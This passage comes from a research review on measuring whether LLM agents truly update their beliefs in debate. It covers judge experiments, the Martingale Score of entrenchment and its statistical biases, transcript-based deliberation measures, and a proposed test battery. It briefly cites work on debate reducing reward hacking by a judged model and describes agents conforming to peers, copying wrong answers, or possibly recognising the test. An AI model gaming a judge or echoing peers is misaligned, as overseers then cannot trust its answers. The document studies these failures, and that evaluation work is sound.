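Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first speech. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the better judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, and their scores did not change measurably. The judges gave no verdict between speeches and read the full and shortened transcripts separately, so they weren't just sticking to an earlier verdict. The debaters probably had little to add once the critic had named a flaw that the judge could test.

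Rebuttals may matter more when the first criticism is misleading. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained models on an AI judge's verdicts. When they weakened the judge so that it couldn't solve the problems alone, the second debater easily swayed it if the first had no chance to reply. When the first could reply, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics, and accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge in debates without a reply. The researchers treat this as tentative evidence that extra turns help. Elasky and colleagues tested only verdicts on finished debates, and say that rebuttals could still be useful in training.

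The weakened judge gained more from an extra turn than the standard judge did, while the weakest judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from a critic. These results are compatible if a judge benefits only when it is weak enough to need help but capable enough to check that help. A judge may also be able to check help on one task but not on another. For example, a lay reader can check whether a quotation supports a claim, but may be unable to tell which of two readings of evidence law is correct.

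Debate can help judges more easily when the debaters have something new to show them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters could quote from a story that the judges had not read, and human judges were more accurate and better calibrated than with a single adviser. Elasky and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that part of it came from finding evidence rather than from better reasoning. Rahman and colleagues' debaters also supplied scientific sources, so their judges may have been responding to new facts as much as to the arguments. In Carro and colleagues' debates on moral questions, the debaters had no hidden text to quote and no calculation for the judge to repeat, and the verdict depended far more on the question than on who was arguing.

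## How to measure real updating

Most studies of debate report how many answers changed, whether the participants ended up agreeing, or whether the final answer was right, but none of these measures updating.

Flip rates, the share of agents that change their answers, don't reliably measure updating because an agent's answer can change when its belief doesn't, and vice versa. If ten agents guess at random twice on a yes-or-no question, about five will change their answers without having learned anything.

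Agreement can come from copying. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer to a sum is 40 and three agents open with 20, 40 and 50. The second agent switches to 20 because the first one said so, and then the third does the same. A measure that rewards consensus would count this debate as a success.

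Final accuracy can be perfect even when the debate had no effect. Three agents that start with the right answer and repeat it for five rounds score 100%, and so do three agents that start with wrong answers and reach the right one by arguing.

### The Martingale Score

A Bayesian can't predict the direction of their own next change of mind. He and colleagues turned this martingale property into a score in December 2025. For each question they take a starting belief b, written as a probability, and the change Δb that follows. They then fit a straight line through all the questions:

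Δb = M × b + c

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If the property holds, M is zero on average and gets closer to zero as the number of questions grows. A positive M means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues read as entrenchment. A negative M means high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise.

Here is an invented data set with four questions:

| Question | Starting belief | Final belief | Change |
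|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is zero. To get the slope, we subtract 0.5 from each starting belief, multiply each difference by the change in that belief, add the results, and divide by the sum of the squared differences. That gives (0.030 − 0.002 − 0.002 + 0.030) / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.056 / 0.20 = 0.28. The agent looks entrenched, although its belief moved toward 0.5 on questions 2 and 3. The score measures a tendency across many questions and can't be used to tell whether a single answer was entrenched.

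The score doesn't require an answer key, so it can also be used for questions of opinion. But a score of zero doesn't prove that an agent is rational. The witch trials that Friedrich Spee described would pass the test. If belief in guilt rises by 0.1 wherever it starts, the slope M is zero and the bias appears only in the constant c. If every belief moves halfway to certainty of guilt, the lowest beliefs rise most and M is −0.5, which indicates the opposite of entrenchment. Researchers should therefore report the constant as well as the slope.

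### Scores by domain, model and method

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on three kinds of question: forecasts of events after the models' training data ended; opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite counterarguments; and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself. In both settings, it received no special instructions, was advised to be critical of its first opinion, or was told to argue only for its existing belief.

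Of the 54 combinations in which a model reasoned alone, 51 had a positive score. Each figure in the table is the average of the published scores for 18 combinations.

| Questions | Chain of thought | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| Opinions | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.057 | 0.143 |

He and colleagues report a higher average of 0.086 for chain of thought on paper acceptance, but their published scores produce that average only if the three negative scores are counted as positive.

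These scores apply to each step of reasoning, so small values can compound. With a score of 0.04, a belief's distance from the point where the line predicts no change grows by 4% per step. A belief that starts 10 percentage points from that point would be about 15 points away after ten steps.

He and colleagues conclude from a regression on the pooled data that debate reduces entrenchment. The averages support this for forecasts and opinions, but for paper acceptance, debate's entrenchment score is two and a half times that of chain of thought. The comparison is also rough because each step is a paragraph in a chain of thought but probably a whole speech in a debate. The two copies of the model argue for assigned sides, so the measured belief is that of an observer reading the debate, not a debater.

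DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the others. Telling models to be critical made almost no difference: the average score was 0.072, compared with 0.075 without instructions. Telling them to argue only for their existing belief raised the average slightly, to 0.082, but also produced all three negative scores, on paper acceptance. A measure of entrenchment should not fall below zero when a model is told to entrench itself. The scores may be negative because a model given this instruction takes an extreme position immediately, after which its belief can only move back.

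He and colleagues compared the Martingale Score with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. When models reasoned alone about forecasts, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one above 0.25, so entrenched models did worse than if they had always answered 50%. The link remained when the researchers controlled for model, prompt and method, but it is a correlation across setups. They acknowledge that they could not show it for paper acceptance.

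### What else can move the slope

Noise in the rating of the starting belief lowers the score. If the first rating happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower even when the belief hasn't changed. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes the same problem in medical research. Many trials of blood pressure drugs reported the largest falls in the patients with the highest first readings, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent for those patients. The pattern disappeared under a more appropriate analysis.

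Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, calculated the size of this bias. If true beliefs have variance V and the measurement errors have variance σ², a perfectly rational agent scores −σ² / (V + σ²) instead of zero. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the beliefs and 0.1 for the errors, the score is −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.2, which is larger in magnitude than all but two of the 108 scores that He and colleagues published.

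The remedy is to predict each change from the belief before the current one:

corrected M = Cov(Δb(t), b(t−1)) / Cov(b(t), b(t−1))

An error in the earlier rating affects neither the current rating nor the change that follows, so it no longer biases the slope. In a simulation of a Bayesian agent with realistic noise, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected one was +0.002. The correction needs at least three ratings with independent errors.

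This kind of noise can't explain the positive scores of models reasoning alone, and their true slopes may be even higher. But it could hide some entrenchment in the debates about forecasts.

Akke and colleagues then applied the corrected score to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of ten rounds, the models chose laboratory experiments and then saw the results. The scores were negative at every step, which means the models overreacted to new data. They changed their beliefs about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. This need not contradict the earlier findings, because the models that He and colleagues tested received no new information while they reasoned. A model may become entrenched in its view when it has only its own text, but overreact when it receives new data.

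An underconfident first answer can produce a positive slope even when the model isn't biased towards that answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 when the information it already has justifies 0.8, and 0.4 when that information justifies 0.2. If it then reasons well, both probabilities move further from 0.5, and the slope is steeply positive. But the expected Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, whereas entrenchment should make it worse. The study's link between high scores and poor forecasts suggests that underconfidence is not the main explanation there. Yet beliefs in the study also moved slightly towards the truth on average, so part of the slope may be harmless. Questions of opinion can't be checked this way because they have no outcomes to score the answers against.

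Another problem is that GPT-4o rated the beliefs, acting as "an independent observer" that received the question and the complete list of reasoning steps. Its first entry recorded its own belief before any step, so some starting beliefs may have been GPT-4o's rather than those of the model under test. Hindsight may also have affected its earlier ratings, because its input included the end of the reasoning.

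The slope would rise if knowing how the reasoning ends influenced the judge's rating of where it started. For example, a rational agent might start at 0.5 on every question and be equally likely to move to 0.3 or 0.7. If the judge rates the start as 0.45 when the reasoning ends low and 0.55 when it ends high, the agent will seem to move further in the direction it already leaned every time, and so look entrenched because of the judge's mistake. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with other models' at 0.75 to 0.78 and with two people's at 0.88 and 0.72, but all of these raters had the same task and could have made the same mistake. Showing the judge the reasoning one step at a time would prevent this mistake.

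Researchers can also measure updating without a judge if they have access to the model's answer probabilities, as in *From Drift to Coherence*. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures how closely a model's updates correlate with the correct Bayesian update in games where that update can be calculated. In early rounds, beliefs read from the model's internal activity followed Bayes' rule much more closely than its stated beliefs did. A poor score based on stated beliefs may therefore partly reflect how the model reports its beliefs.

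### Scoring the discussion itself

Pitre and colleagues score debate transcripts rather than the agents' underlying beliefs. Each agent states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in every round, and a judge model rates the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1. They use four measures of the process and two of the outcome.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Engagement | Average size of the changes in position, each multiplied by the rating of its reasoning |
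| Responsiveness | How often agents move closer to the rest of the group, weighted by the same ratings |
| Influence asymmetry | How unevenly agents attract others to their previous positions |
| Balance | Low if views converge in a single round, or keep converging and diverging |
| Stability | Share of agents that could not do better by changing their final position alone |
| Welfare | Average change in the agents' satisfaction |

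Influence asymmetry is 1 − H(p) / log A, where p is each agent's share of the total influence, H(p) = −Σ p log p, and A is the number of agents. It is 0 if all agents are equally influential and 1 if a single agent has all the influence. In the example that began with 20, 40 and 50, the first agent gains a point when the second adopts 20. When the third adopts it too, the first and second agents gain a point each, because both had just given that answer. If the reasoning ratings are equal, the shares are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the asymmetry is 0.42. This understates how far the first agent dominated, because the second agent earned its point for an answer it had only copied.

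A more serious flaw is that responsiveness can reward conformity. In multiple-choice debates, an agent counts as responsive if it switches to an answer that has more support among the other agents than its old one had. Suppose two agents answer 18 to the cube question and one gives the right answer, 31. If the lone agent switches to 18, it counts as responsive. If one of the other two follows the factorisation and switches to 31, it doesn't count as responsive, because each answer had one supporter among the other agents. The rating of the reasoning is the only safeguard against rewarding the bad switch, and it can't give credit for the good one.

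Balance also depends on the debatable view that good discussion converges gradually and without reversals. Its formula is (1 − largest convergence in one round / total convergence) × (1 − reversals / (T − 2)), where T is the number of rounds. Balance is about 0.67 if the spread of positions falls steadily from 1.5 to 0.6 over three exchanges, but zero if one decisive proof causes the whole fall at once.

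The measures detect the faults they target. When Pitre and colleagues told GPT-4o agents never to change position, engagement fell by 81%. Telling agents to ignore one another lowered responsiveness by 79%, and making one agent a dictator lowered equality of influence by 83%.

To compare the measures with human judgement, the researchers asked three annotators to choose the better deliberation in each of 60 pairs of debates on city planning and 60 on politics. The figures below show how often each measure matched the annotators' majority choice, with a range across GPT-4o, Qwen2.5, Gemini 1.5 and mixed groups, where chance is 0.50.

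| Signal | City planning | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.53–0.57 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Score from a judge model | 0.58–0.63 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Four process measures combined | 0.72–0.75 | 0.70–0.74 |

With only 60 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points, but the process measures did better in every group. But the annotators had instructions to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence, which are close to what the measures calculate. The agreement therefore shows that the formulas capture these qualities roughly as people see them, though it is weak evidence that anyone in the debates changed their mind for a good reason.

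Pitre and colleagues also ran debates on 100 MMLU-Pro questions. When the first majority was wrong, debates with high process scores recovered the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. Some of this difference is built into the measures, because a group has to change answers to recover, and changing answers raises engagement. Accuracy also levelled off or fell at the highest process scores, so maximising those scores could make the answers worse.

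### A proposed test battery

Testing what would have happened if the arguments had been different requires experiments, because neither the Martingale Score nor a transcript can show it. The battery of experiments proposed below combines designs that researchers have mostly published separately.

| Test | What the researchers change | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers before and after | They question each agent in calls that the other agents never see | Whether a public change is also a private one |
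| No peers | The agent reconsiders alone | Changes that don't depend on discussion |
| Answers without reasons | Agents see only what their peers chose | The pull of numbers |
| Swapped reasons | Peers' answers stay, but irrelevant or flawed reasons replace the originals | The effect of what the reasons say |
| Permuted order | Speakers and evidence appear in every order | Order effects |
| Random first verdict | Each agent reads that it first chose a verdict that the researchers drew at random | The pull of an early verdict |

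The private answers should come from calls with the same role and instructions as the debate, since debate instructions alone can change a model's answer. For its baseline, *When Order Matters* uses each agent's standalone answer under the same personality prompt.

Swapped reasons should match the originals in length and tone, and should be tested in several wordings. When Hao and colleagues tried three versions of their generic text, the share of GPT-4o agents that adopted the wrong answer ranged from 20% to 39%, although each version was tested on its own set of cases.

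Researchers should test for order effects within the procedure they care about, because a model can pass such a test in one format and fail it in another. They should also record beliefs after every round. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates between a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent in all six speaking orders. The order shifted attitudes in the early rounds, but the final attitudes were mostly alike. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the order of the same documents on a page of search results. For nine of ten models, the first document gained an advantage of 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the experiment detected an order effect in only one model.

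*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) offers a useful model for testing the effect of a random first verdict. Its AI judges compared two fixed summaries, one written by a language model and one by older software. The judges saw no labels, true labels, swapped labels or a credible badge that contained no information. The researchers checked whether the labels changed the verdict and, where the verdict stayed the same, whether the explanation shifted to suit the label. The second check detects rationalization that a count of verdicts would miss. A jury version could include a similar placebo by telling some agents only that they had reviewed the case before.

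Random assignment is also better than removing the first vote, which Ersoz did in some of the film-jury runs. Ersoz never reversed the assigned votes, so those runs can't show what the same juror would have done if they had started with the opposite vote.

The questions should range from easy to unanswerable. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports how far an arbitrary number in the prompt shifted gpt-oss-120B's estimates toward it, on an index where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model in effect repeated the number. The typical value was 0 for well-known facts and 0.90 to 1.01 for invented quantities, compared with about 0.49 for people. Testing only one of these two kinds of question would have missed the difference between them.

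### Comparing the early verdict with the evidence

Suppose agents deliberate on an invented burglary case in which the decisive evidence is a fingerprint. The researchers tell a randomly chosen half of the groups that they first voted guilty, and the other half that they first voted not guilty. They also run the case without the fingerprint. The table shows how often the groups end with a guilty verdict.

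| Case file | Started at guilty | Started at not guilty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fingerprint | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Without the fingerprint | 25% | 5% | 15% |

With the full file, the early verdict shifts the outcome by 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points. Removing the fingerprint lowers the average outcome from 55% to 15%, so the evidence shifts it by 40 points. The margin of error on the 30-point shift is about 13 points either way with 100 runs in each cell, and about 4 with 1,000. More runs of one case don't show whether the result holds for other cases, so the battery also needs many cases.

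The researchers drew the early verdict at random, so it contains no information about the burglary and its effect should usually be close to zero. But the agents don't know the verdict was random, and an agent that believes it has already judged the case carefully has some reason to trust its earlier verdict. To separate trust in an earlier judgement from attachment to one's own, researchers would attribute the same verdict to a different agent in some runs, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma.

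The effect of the evidence has no such fixed target, since it depends on how strong the evidence is. Removing a minor witness instead of the fingerprint might rightly move the outcome by only 5 points. Verdicts can also exaggerate small changes of belief, because an agent that goes from 49% to 51% sure of guilt may change its vote every time. The two numbers therefore don't show that evidence is a third more important than the early verdict in these groups. They are most useful for comparing procedures or models on the same cases.

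| Early-verdict effect | Evidence effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Updating on the evidence |
| High | High | Updating, with inertia |
| High | Low | Ratification of the early verdict |
| Low | Low | A default answer, or chance |

The best result is a small early-verdict effect and a large evidence effect, but it doesn't show that the discussion helped. If removing the fingerprint also moves agents by 40 points when they reconsider alone, they are responding to the case file and may be ignoring one another. The tests with missing and swapped reasons show whether the peers' arguments added anything.

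The invented groups respond strongly to both the evidence and the early verdict, and many would have reached the other verdict from a different start. A designer might hide agents' earlier votes or delay the first vote, then run the tests again. If the effect of the early verdict fell to 10 points and the effect of the evidence stayed at 40, the new procedure would depend less on its starting point.

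When the early-verdict effect is large and the evidence effect is small, the discussion mostly preserves the early verdict. Before concluding this, researchers should check that nothing else in the file, such as a confession, proves the same point as the fingerprint.

When the assigned vote and the evidence both have little effect on the verdict, the outcome rates help explain why. If 95% of groups convict under every condition, the model may have a default answer that neither can change, or the rest of the case file may be enough to convict. If about half convict under every condition, the outcome is probably close to random.

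### What the battery cannot show

An agent may give up an assigned verdict more easily than one it reached by reasoning. Researchers can partly check this by asking the same model for its first verdict many times with the same prompt. Whether a run starts with a guilty verdict then depends only on sampling, so the starting verdicts are effectively assigned at random too. But each of these verdicts comes with its own reasons, and the agent may be following those reasons rather than the verdict itself.

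Even a complete set of results would leave an agent's hidden leanings uncertain. When Pokharel and Dantu fitted their model of hidden anchors, the anchor's pull was about equally strong in all three model families. Llama stood out because its anchor lay far from its first stated opinions. An agent like this could abandon a planted verdict and drift to a conclusion it was always likely to reach. The battery would show a low early-verdict effect, and only the test without evidence would suggest that something else had settled the outcome.

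Agents may also recognise the experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the model's conformity depended on the prompt naming the classic experiment, but naming the experiment barely changed the effect of arbitrary numbers. A test that closely resembles a famous study could therefore measure what the model has read about human behaviour.

Finally, the battery can't show whether a group was right to move in response to evidence. A 40-point response to a forged fingerprint would look the same as a 40-point response to a genuine one. To tell them apart, researchers would have to include cases with known answers and plant detectable flaws in some of the evidence.
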